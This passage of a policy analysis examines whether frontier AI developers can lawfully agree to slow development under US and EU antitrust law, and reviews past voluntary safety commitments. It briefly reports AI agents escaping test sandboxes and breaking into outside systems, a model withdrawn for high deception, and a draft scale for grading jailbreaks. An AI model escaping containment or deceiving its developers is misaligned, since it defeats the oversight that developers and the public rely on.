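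The Court ruled that this was the wrong kind of argument. Under the rule of reason, courts consider whether an agreement helps or harms competition, not whether competition is good for the public, because Congress settled that when it passed the Act. The justices called the society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies this passage to AI. The justices added that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can also hurt people, and that courts cannot protect the public by granting the manufacturers monopoly privileges. Anyone who thinks an industry is too dangerous for competition therefore has to persuade Congress.

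A safety defence can therefore fail under either test. If the agreement is automatically illegal, the court does not consider safety at all. Under the rule of reason, it may hear the argument but still refuse to count it. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court condemned a boycott by Washington lawyers who represented poor defendants and refused new cases until the city raised their fees, even though better pay might have meant better representation.

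The Court does not automatically condemn every agreement between rivals. In 1984 it declined to apply the automatic rule to limits on televised college football, because a league cannot exist without agreed rules, though it still struck the limits down. In 1999 it called for a closer look at a dental association's restrictions on advertising, partly because patients find it hard to judge dentists' claims. Institute for Law & AI's *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* notes that some opinions have applied the gentler test to professions' own standards. But AI developers are companies, not a licensed profession.

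Felstead suggests that a court might treat frontier AI as different in kind because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. This is the best moral argument for an exception, but it is very close to the argument the Court told the engineers to take to Congress. The companies would probably do better to argue that safety is a quality buyers want but cannot check themselves. That might get them a full trial under the rule of reason, though they would still be far from winning.

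### Three agreements put to the tests

Suppose that after the July intrusion OpenAI had sent Anthropic and Google a technical account of how its agents left their sandboxes, and the others had promised to do the same after their own accidents. This would limit nobody's output and help everybody fix the same flaw, so a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason and probably approve. But a report that also mentioned launch dates or prices could help rivals coordinate. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that even access to an unreleased model might let a competitor infer commercial plans. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but used only models already on sale, and Felstead thinks fear of the regulators may have been a reason.

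A common testing standard carries somewhat more risk. Suppose the companies write one test for whether a model can break into software on its own, publish it, and let anyone use it. Customers can then compare products, which helps competition. The agreement becomes much harder to defend if the companies also promise one another not to release a model that fails.

Companies can also rig a standard against a rival. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, faced competition from plastic. They recruited people to join the association that writes the American fire-safety code and vote against plastic at its annual meeting, which rejected it by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability. An AI test written by three closed developers could similarly exclude open-weight models, whether or not anyone intended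 it.

Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agree that none of them will use more than 10^27 operations in a training run before 2028. This agreement involves no joint project, only a promise to do less, much like the bakers' 500 loaves. The companies could reply that operations are an ingredient, not a product, and that they would still compete on price, service and better algorithms. But the whole purpose of the cap is to delay the release of more capable models. Even the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group that considers much collaboration between competitors beneficial, lists the suppression of innovation among the harms that matter.

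Some of this suspicion comes from a 1969 case in which the US Department of Justice accused the big car makers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. They settled without a trial, so no court decided which test applied. AI developers would say that they are holding back a technology that threatens the public, whereas the car makers were accused of holding back one that protected it. That difference matters morally, but neither test clearly allows for it.

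The design of a pause also changes the risk. Felstead's 2025 paper works through four versions that Alaga and Schuett described.

| Version | What the developers do | Risk under the Sherman Act |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing contract | They promise one another to stop when any model fails a test | High; a court could find it automatically illegal |
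| Shared auditor | Each signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to stop | Somewhat lower, but one company's failure still halts the others |
| Legal requirement | They stop because a law obliges them to | None |

An independent auditor with fixed criteria would help the developers in court, but signing contracts with one does not remove the antitrust problem, because each developer signs on the understanding that the others will too. Felstead observes that the features that make a pause work (commitment, notification, verification and penalties for defectors) also prove to a court that rivals made an agreement, so under American law a compact becomes riskier the more binding it is.

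### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly Musk's xAI) in federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they allege that the companies agreed to improve their models more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that this makes a subscription worth less.

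The plaintiffs rely mostly on public evidence, including the essay of 12 September and the approving replies that Altman, Musk and Hassabis posted the same day. AsiaOne's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that they also cite the staff statement of July as a sign that coordination had begun earlier. They object to what the complaint calls a "shortcut", in which collective restraint replaces each company's own responsibility, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

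The plaintiffs' biggest problem is proving an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint has to contain facts that plausibly suggest one, and similar behavior by rivals is not enough. Four executives praised the same idea in public, but no one named a speed, a date or a penalty. Musk's reply was three words long, and he later said that research was unlikely to slow. The July statement is even weaker evidence, because its signatories were asking the government for help, and American law generally protects joint lobbying.

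The subscribers' case is also weak on harm. Three of the defendants released new flagship models within ten days of one another in November, so subscribers would have to show that they would have received something even better without the alleged pact. No one can observe or price that hypothetical model. In a separate case, ChatGPT users sued Microsoft over OpenAI's use of its cloud, and a federal judge in California dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The facts of that case are quite different, but the dismissal shows that being a dissatisfied subscriber is not enough to sustain an antitrust claim.

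The plaintiffs would have an arguable case, though. An agreement need not be written or secret, and a court can infer one from what executives say and then do. Altman's remark that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption could also look bad to a jury, although he was talking about giving the public confidence, not about a joint cap. The damages could be large. If ten million subscribers paid $240 a year each and a jury found that the slowdown had cost them 5% of the value, their loss would be $120 million a year. Tripling the damages would bring that to $360 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies.

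So far the parties have argued about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and to invoke arbitration, a private process that companies often write into their terms of service. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs opposed this in late October. By 16 November the judge had refused to separate the company from the other defendants, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). That ruling does not settle whether anyone broke the law. If the companies now adopted the common thresholds that OpenAI proposed on 30 November, the plaintiffs would have much better evidence of an agreement than they had when they sued.

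### What the enforcers have said

Current and former officials of both parties were skeptical of an exemption, according to statements collected on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' analyses. Andrew Ferguson, the Republican chairman of the FTC, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Lina Khan, his Democratic predecessor, argued that existing law covers dangerous or defective products and that AI is not exempt from it.

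Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, was more welcoming. He thought current law allowed some cooperation on safety, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern, and was reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. He also said companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products.

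These reassurances fit an exchange of incident reports much better than a cap on training. In explaining his position, Woodward alluded to an official statement about sharing information on cyber threats, and companies that share information can still each decide how fast to go. None of the four officials said that rivals may agree to slow down, so the assurance that safety cooperation is already legal offers little reassurance to developers who want a pacing agreement.

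The FTC has meanwhile begun investigating several leading AI companies, but not for collusion. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes an inquiry into possibly unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. The firm expects the commission to demand documents and testimony from executives. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the White House task force that is considering how existing liability law applies to AI. His approach is to punish each company for its own misconduct, which might make developers more careful without any agreement between them.

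Congress has come closer to granting AI companies an antitrust exemption than the public argument suggests. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026, though it apparently did not survive later negotiations. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that the companies had since approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator often hostile to large technology companies, had already told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

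Antitrust specialists are nearly as reluctant. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of them whether a joint slowdown should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection, and published their anonymous answers on 17 November in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The most common view was that Congress should not pass an exemption but that guidance from the agencies would help. One expert said industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another warned that *Professional Engineers* may rule out weighing safety against lost competition.

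The Chamber does not say how many respondents it had, so the answers are useful for their reasoning but cannot be read as a poll. Respondents who opposed an exemption did not necessarily oppose limits. One of the firmest opponents of an exemption thought developers' incentives had already proved inadequate and wanted the government to regulate frontier AI before anything went wrong.

### The ways round the problem

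Miller writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than one might think from the argument about a waiver. How much room they have depends on what they want to do together.

| Route | What it offers | Would it protect a joint cap on training? |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan | Only from the department, and only if it approves |
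| Policy statement like the one of 2014 | Both agencies explain which exchanges they consider harmless | Not on the 2014 model, which dealt with cyber threats |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason for joint research, and single instead of triple damages after notification | No |
| Standard-setting body | The rule of reason for the body's own work on standards | No, only the writing of the standard |
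| Statutory exemption | Congress releases specified conduct from antitrust law | Yes, if the text covers it |
| Statute or lawful order that imposes the cap | Companies obey a rule instead of making an agreement | Yes |

A business review letter is the quickest option that addresses a specific plan. The companies describe what they intend to do, and the department answers before they do it. Several of the Chamber's experts recommended this. But the letter does not bind customers or the states, and the department can change its mind. According to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, the states opposed exceptions for particular industries in their comments on possible guidance. A favourable letter might therefore not persuade them.

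According to the 2014 statement, companies could normally share technical details of cyber threats, such as the signature of a piece of malicious software. A year later Congress turned this guidance into a legal exemption. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar law for AI, which would let companies exchange "information or assistance" to prevent or reduce the risks of frontier models. That wording would suit incident reports well, but a court might not accept a promise to stop training as "assistance".

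In December 2024 the agencies withdrew broader guidance, their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) criticises the withdrawal for removing useful safe harbours. The agencies had presumed most collaborations harmless if the partners held no more than 20% of the market or, for joint research, if at least three independent rivals were doing comparable work. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into new guidelines, and ICLE, a law and economics centre, proposed a limit of 25% for research. None of these thresholds would help a pacing agreement much, because it works only if nearly all the leading companies join, which would put their combined share far above the limits and leave no comparable rivals outside.

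Congress passed the first version of the research act in 1984 to speed up American technology, which is the opposite of a pause's purpose. The act covers joint experiments, testing and the exchange of research data. It excludes agreements that restrict what members sell and most promises that limit a member's other research. Felstead proposes an amendment that would cover pauses if they respond to a specific danger, have a time limit, and are open to review. The act also treats standard-setting bodies leniently, but not the companies that take part in them.

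A government order would be the strongest protection short of a statute, but only if it had legal authority. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus petrol to raise prices and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that officials cannot make a scheme legal by tacitly approving it. A friendly meeting with Woodward or a signing ceremony at the White House would not protect a cap either.

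Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president invite competitors to make a voluntary agreement that serves national defence, and members who follow it gain a legal defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. In 2020 the government used this power to let medical equipment suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. It is uncertain whether the power could cover an agreement to slow AI, and using it would depend on a president who has rejected a slowdown.

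The simplest solution is a statute that sets the limit itself. It removes the antitrust problem almost entirely, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with anyone, though Felstead calls it the least likely option in the near term. An exemption only permits companies to agree, and they might agree on a weak limit or none at all.

### The European rule

A worldwide group would also have to satisfy the European Union, which applies its competition rules to foreign companies whose agreements affect its market. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Its examples include agreements that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment", and a cap on training would limit technical development. As in America, the authorities condemn some agreements for their object alone and examine the effects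 of others. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. A prohibited agreement is also void, so the members could not enforce it against a member that broke it.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The three companies were allowed to develop the equipment together, but they broke the law by agreeing that none of them would use the equipment's full potential.

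Article 101 has a written exception, which section 1 of the Sherman Act lacks. An agreement is lawful if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. The companies have to prove all four conditions. In a decision published in 2000, the Commission used the exception to approve an agreement among washing machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models. It counted the benefit to the environment as well as the lower electricity bills.

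The manufacturers' agreement is the most encouraging precedent for a joint limit in either system, but they removed their worst machines and went on competing to build better ones, whereas a cap on training would hold back the most capable models. The developers would have to show that safer AI is a form of progress that benefits consumers, and that enough competition remains below the cap. Europe's top court has also accepted some professional rules that restrict competition for a legitimate public purpose, an exception the American engineers did not have. In 2023 it made clear that this exception does not cover agreements whose object is to restrict competition.

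A US antitrust waiver would not protect AI developers from EU competition law. When the European Commission fined foreign wood pulp producers for fixing prices, the American producers cited a US law that exempts export cartels. The Court of Justice ruled in 1988 that the law allowed such cartels but did not require them, so the companies could have obeyed both US and EU law. A waiver for AI developers would also allow an agreement without requiring it. If they wanted to include Chinese developers, they would also have to address China's Anti-Monopoly Law, which likewise lists limits on the development of new technology among the agreements it prohibits.

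## What earlier joint promises required, and whether companies kept them

Competition law has not stopped AI companies from making promises together, but those promises have rarely limited anyone's output. Since 2023, leading developers have signed at least five joint texts, usually hosted by a government. The latest, the Paris Call of November 2026, has no compliance record yet. Of the other four, only the 2024 Seoul commitments included a promise to stop under certain conditions.

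### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to President Biden. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple followed in July 2024.

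The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to let outsiders do the same. They would share information about dangers, protect model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and reward people who reported flaws. They would also label AI-made sound and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press pointed out on the day of the announcement that some of these promises called for outside oversight, but the companies gave no detail on who would audit the technology or hold them accountable.

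The July text applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market, so a company somewhat behind the leaders had no obligations for its next release. The September version fixed this by applying to any new model more powerful than the same company's previous best.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a passage from the original commitments. The team looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 76% of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

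The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, Anthropic had 24, and Apple came last with 4. Scores also varied widely between promises.

| What the companies promised | Companies that showed they did it |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 |
| Report what people should not use it for | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
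| Red-team for every risk named in the text | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company kept the promise that also serves as advertising. The lowest average score for a whole commitment was 17%, for protecting model weights, with eleven companies scoring zero. Some of these companies barely develop models of their own, and Meta had less to protect because it had released the weights of its flagship model. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-made content, is inflated because half the companies made no audio or visual models and got the points anyway. The companies that did make them still averaged 84%.

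A company could have scored zero in this study because it broke its promise or because it kept the promise without saying so publicly. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft. The scores are therefore better evidence of what the public could check than of what the companies did. Wang and colleagues recommend that future promises include a public report after a set period, such as six months.

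The study also cannot show that the promises changed the companies' behaviour. Companies that signed in July scored 69% on average, and those that signed in September scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the early signatories' business practices.

Companies have since shared more with the government. OpenAI and Anthropic scored that point because they had agreements giving a federal institute access to their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then the 2023 promise was almost three years old, and officials had become worried about the newest models' effects on security.

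Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 voluntary commitments, told Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, that the White House never expected them to be enough, so Biden followed them with an executive order. Trump later revoked the order, but the commitments stayed in place.

### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, within days of the July commitments. Its stated aims included safety research, best practices and sharing information with governments and academics, according to Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

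These six were also the highest scorers in the study by Wang and colleagues, averaging 74% against 41% for the other companies. The Forum publishes technical reports meant partly to help companies comply with such commitments, but its members would probably have scored highest without it. They were among the largest developers, with the most staff to test models and write documents about them, and all six had signed in the first round.

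In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum is now working on a common scale for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes the draft, which is open for comment until 21 December 2026 and covers only cyberattacks. The draft gives each jailbreak up to three points for how much capability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The gain in capability matters most. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic scores zero for capability gain if criminals already sell that service.

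A shared scale for grading flaws lets one company warn another quickly without arguing about what "serious" means. But it does not require a company to fix a critical flaw or withdraw the model that has it.

Nothing the Forum has published gives it the power to inspect a member, fine it or block a release, and it has not publicly expelled anyone. It could presumably end a company's membership, and the company would then lose access to some shared information and its part in the Forum's discussions. Stronger powers would create the antitrust danger that Felstead described. The Forum is useful for writing standards, but the kind of consortium Hassabis has in mind would need much stronger powers.

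### The Munich accord on elections

In February 2024, twenty technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, TikTok and X, signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The number of signatories later grew to 27. The accord covered realistic fakes of candidates and officials, and false information about how to vote. The companies promised to develop ways of tracing such content, assess their models for the risk, try to detect fakes on their platforms and respond "appropriately", though not necessarily by removing them, and tell the public what they were doing.

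Some companies did quite a lot. OpenAI reported that in the month before the American election ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates and the sitting president. Meta reported that its image generator refused 590,000 requests. It also found that AI-made content accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections. These are the companies' own figures, and the last excludes fakes that no fact-checker saw.

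In August 2024, X gave paying users an image generator, part of xAI's chatbot Grok, that readily produced realistic fakes of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. X had signed the accord, but xAI, which Musk also owned, had not. A few weeks earlier, Musk had reposted a video with a cloned Harris voice without mentioning that it was a parody. The other signatories had no means of penalising X, which remained a signatory.

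The Brennan Center for Justice, a law institute in New York, reviewed the signatories' efforts after the elections and criticised the lack of accountability. The companies had not agreed on a common measure of progress, so nobody could measure what they had achieved together. Faked content did less visible damage in 2024 than many had feared. The accord may have helped, but campaigns and pranksters also had older and cheaper ways to mislead voters.

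### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, came closest to a real limit. Sixteen companies from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China signed at first. Four more joined later, including Nvidia and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If the company could not stay below them, it would not develop or deploy the model. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody else had to approve them.

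By March 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Eight of the twenty signatories were missing from the list, among them Mistral AI, Samsung and all three Chinese companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the promise can have produced nine at most. That is still a better result than most voluntary texts can show, and the fixed date probably helped. (xAI met it with a draft. It said it would produce a revised version within three months, and took about six.)

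*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025), from the French nonprofit SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Hardly any framework gave a number for acceptable risk or specified the level of capability at which the company would pause development. Those criteria go beyond the Seoul text, but a promise to stop at an intolerable level of risk means little if nobody can tell when the company has reached it.

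The signatories also promised to be open about how they were carrying out the commitments. Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, as an experimental version, but did not publish a detailed safety report until weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its word, and Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. Both sides could defend their position because the text set no deadline for such a report.

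### How companies loosened their own frameworks

A company can revise a framework it wrote itself. That is sensible in a field that changes this fast, and some revisions have made the rules stricter. In September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks. Several other revisions loosened the rules.

The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it does not meaningfully add to the overall danger, and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's. The revision also removed persuasion, such as large-scale political manipulation, from the tracked risks. OpenAI said its usage policies and other rules were a better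 place to deal with it.

The clause about rivals is candid, and it illustrates the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose one careless developer releases a model with no protection against misuse in cyberattacks, and OpenAI then lowers its safeguards somewhat. A third company with a similar clause can cite both of them to justify lowering its own. OpenAI's conditions should slow this process, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

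Anthropic made the strongest individual promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause training if its safety measures were inadequate for its models' abilities. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed the security standard that would soon apply to that model, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated thieves among the company's own staff. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause.

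Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone while competitors continued would not help anyone. The company also argued that governments had not produced the regulation it had hoped for, and that tests for dangerous abilities were less conclusive than it had expected. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy still allows for a delay if Anthropic leads the field and considers the risk of catastrophe significant, and it adds regular public risk reports.

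Kaplan's argument may be correct, and it is consistent with what Amodei wrote seven months later, when he asked for limits that would cover everybody. But Anthropic gave up its own limit before any joint or legal one existed to replace it, and customers and staff who had relied on the promise could not enforce it.

Google gave a similar reason in February 2025, when it removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build weapons or surveillance tools that break international norms. The pledge was an ethical policy, separate from Google's safety framework. Hassabis and a colleague cited the global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win.

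### The White House accord of September 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic and Meta had joined OpenAI in disclosing that their models had reached systems outside the company during testing. Anthropic had reported four such cases (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The administration responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September. Trump has ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

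Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Hindustan Times lists executives who came to the meeting but did not sign: Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir, a data company. Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir had all signed the 2023 commitments.

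The accord describes four layers of control. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set dates for these layers. The dates in the table come from The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and TNOnline's *gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança*.

| Layer | What each company should do | What it agreed on 3 December |
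|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use; keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a plan and timetable by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
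| Board committee | Oversee the work and receive the reports | "Aim" to hold a meeting that reviews compliance by 31 January 2027 |

Connor Martin used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for the American committee that reviews foreign investment. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he quotes the pact's phrase "we believe each company should implement" and says a government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from any real agreement, because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. He finds the word "will" only where the companies say they will meet regularly to set standards.

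The companies that signed the White House AI accord did commit themselves, but to something very loose. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a closing sentence in which the signatories declare that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, points out in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* that the text leaves "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined. Business Standard notes that it also sets no common testing method and provides for no government-appointed auditor. A company could therefore keep its promise in full by writing undemanding controls and paying an auditor to confirm that they work as written.

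The promise also has no penalty for breaking it and sets no limit on speed. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sanger reports that the companies also agreed to embed outside experts in their development work, but the text calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator, who need not be there all the time.

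The layers do fit the July accident better than anything in the 2023 text, because they cover models still in training and explicitly mention hacking. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began breaking into other systems. An internal team that could take such a warning directly to independent directors might have changed that, provided the directors were willing to overrule management.

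The December dates are an improvement, because by February anyone will be able to ask six companies for the name of their auditor. Oddly, though, the companies are to hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards to audit, and no milestone requires them to publish what the auditors find. The companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, which Nvidia and xAI had not joined when Wang and colleagues scored its members at the end of 2024.

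Laws may fill some of the accord's gaps. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions that Illinois now requires safety audits and that California has created a process for validating AI auditors. The Federal Trade Commission might punish a company for advertising an audit that never took place, though it could not punish one for having no auditor.

The public can read the accord. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration finished another voluntary framework in August, for developers of the most capable models, but declined to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether companies follow it.

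### Which promises survived

The companies have mostly kept promises to publish a document, join a forum or have their models tested, and the largest developers have kept them best. These promises cost little compared with a training run, and anyone can check whether a document exists. Setting a deadline also seems to have helped, as with the twelve Seoul frameworks.

Companies also have a respectable record of keeping promises to add safeguards before a release. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies followed their own frameworks when doing so was inconvenient, though they could still sell their products.

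Companies have a poor record, or at least no visible one, of keeping promises that cost money and whose results outsiders cannot see, such as promises to protect against theft by insiders. Their record on vague promises is also poor, because a company can keep such a promise while acting against its purpose. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with a child-safety organisation, although encryption on Meta's platforms hinders the detection of abuse.

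No company has publicly said that it stopped a model because the Seoul commitments required it to. Developers have held models back on their own judgement, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Sanger reports that OpenAI ended work on GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model showed high levels of deception. These decisions were expensive, which counts against the view that companies never give up revenue for safety. But each company chose when to act and was free not to, and OpenAI had a new flagship on sale within two months. No joint promise made since 2023 has produced a clear case of companies keeping to a limit while losing customers to a rival that ignored it. Anthropic's promise to pause was the most likely to produce such a case, but the company withdrew it after two and a half years because its rivals had not made the same promise.

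## Why the largest developers might stay out or leave

A joint limit would remove Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause, but each member could still gain by breaking the limit in secret. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

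### When keeping a limit pays

The prisoner's dilemma describes a single choice, but developers compete year after year and can respond to what the others did. Economists call this a repeated game. Suppose each company earns 10 per period while everyone keeps to the limit. A company that secretly breaks it earns 16 per period until the others find out. The agreement then collapses, all the companies race, and each earns 6 per period from then on.

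Companies also value later income less than present income. The discount factor, d, is the value of a payment next period as a fraction of the same payment now. If d is 0.9, keeping the limit forever is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, or 100 in total. Cheating for one period and then racing is worth 16 + 54 = 70, so the company keeps the limit. If d is only 0.5, keeping the limit is worth 20 and cheating is worth 22, so it cheats.

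To put this generally, let R be the income while all keep the limit, T the income while cheating, P the income after the collapse, and k the number of periods before the others notice. Keeping the limit pays if

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

| Case | R | T | P | k | Lowest d at which keeping the limit pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick detection | 10 | 16 | 6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Slow detection | 10 | 16 | 6 | 4 | 0.88 |
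| Quick detection, much larger prize for cheating | 10 | 40 | 6 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Slow detection, much larger prize for cheating | 10 | 40 | 6 | 4 | 0.97 |

If a period is three months, slow detection leaves a breach secret for a year. The company then keeps to the limit only if it values next year's income at 60% or more of this year's. If a breach is detected after three months, 13% is enough. Good monitoring can therefore keep even a very impatient company to the limit.

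Most established companies would value next year's income at about 90% of this year's, which is enough to keep them from cheating in all four cases, though only just in the last. But a developer may expect some company to win the AI market permanently, and quite soon. If it puts the chance of that at 15% each quarter, its quarterly discount factor drops to about 0.83, and it would cheat in every case except the first.

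A market in which the winner takes nearly everything also raises the reward for cheating. With T at 40, catching a cheat within three months deters cheating no better than catching one after a year with T at 16. The cheat's lead may also last after the others find out. If the cheat still earns 12 per period after the agreement collapses, compared with 10 for complying, it will cheat however much it values future earnings.

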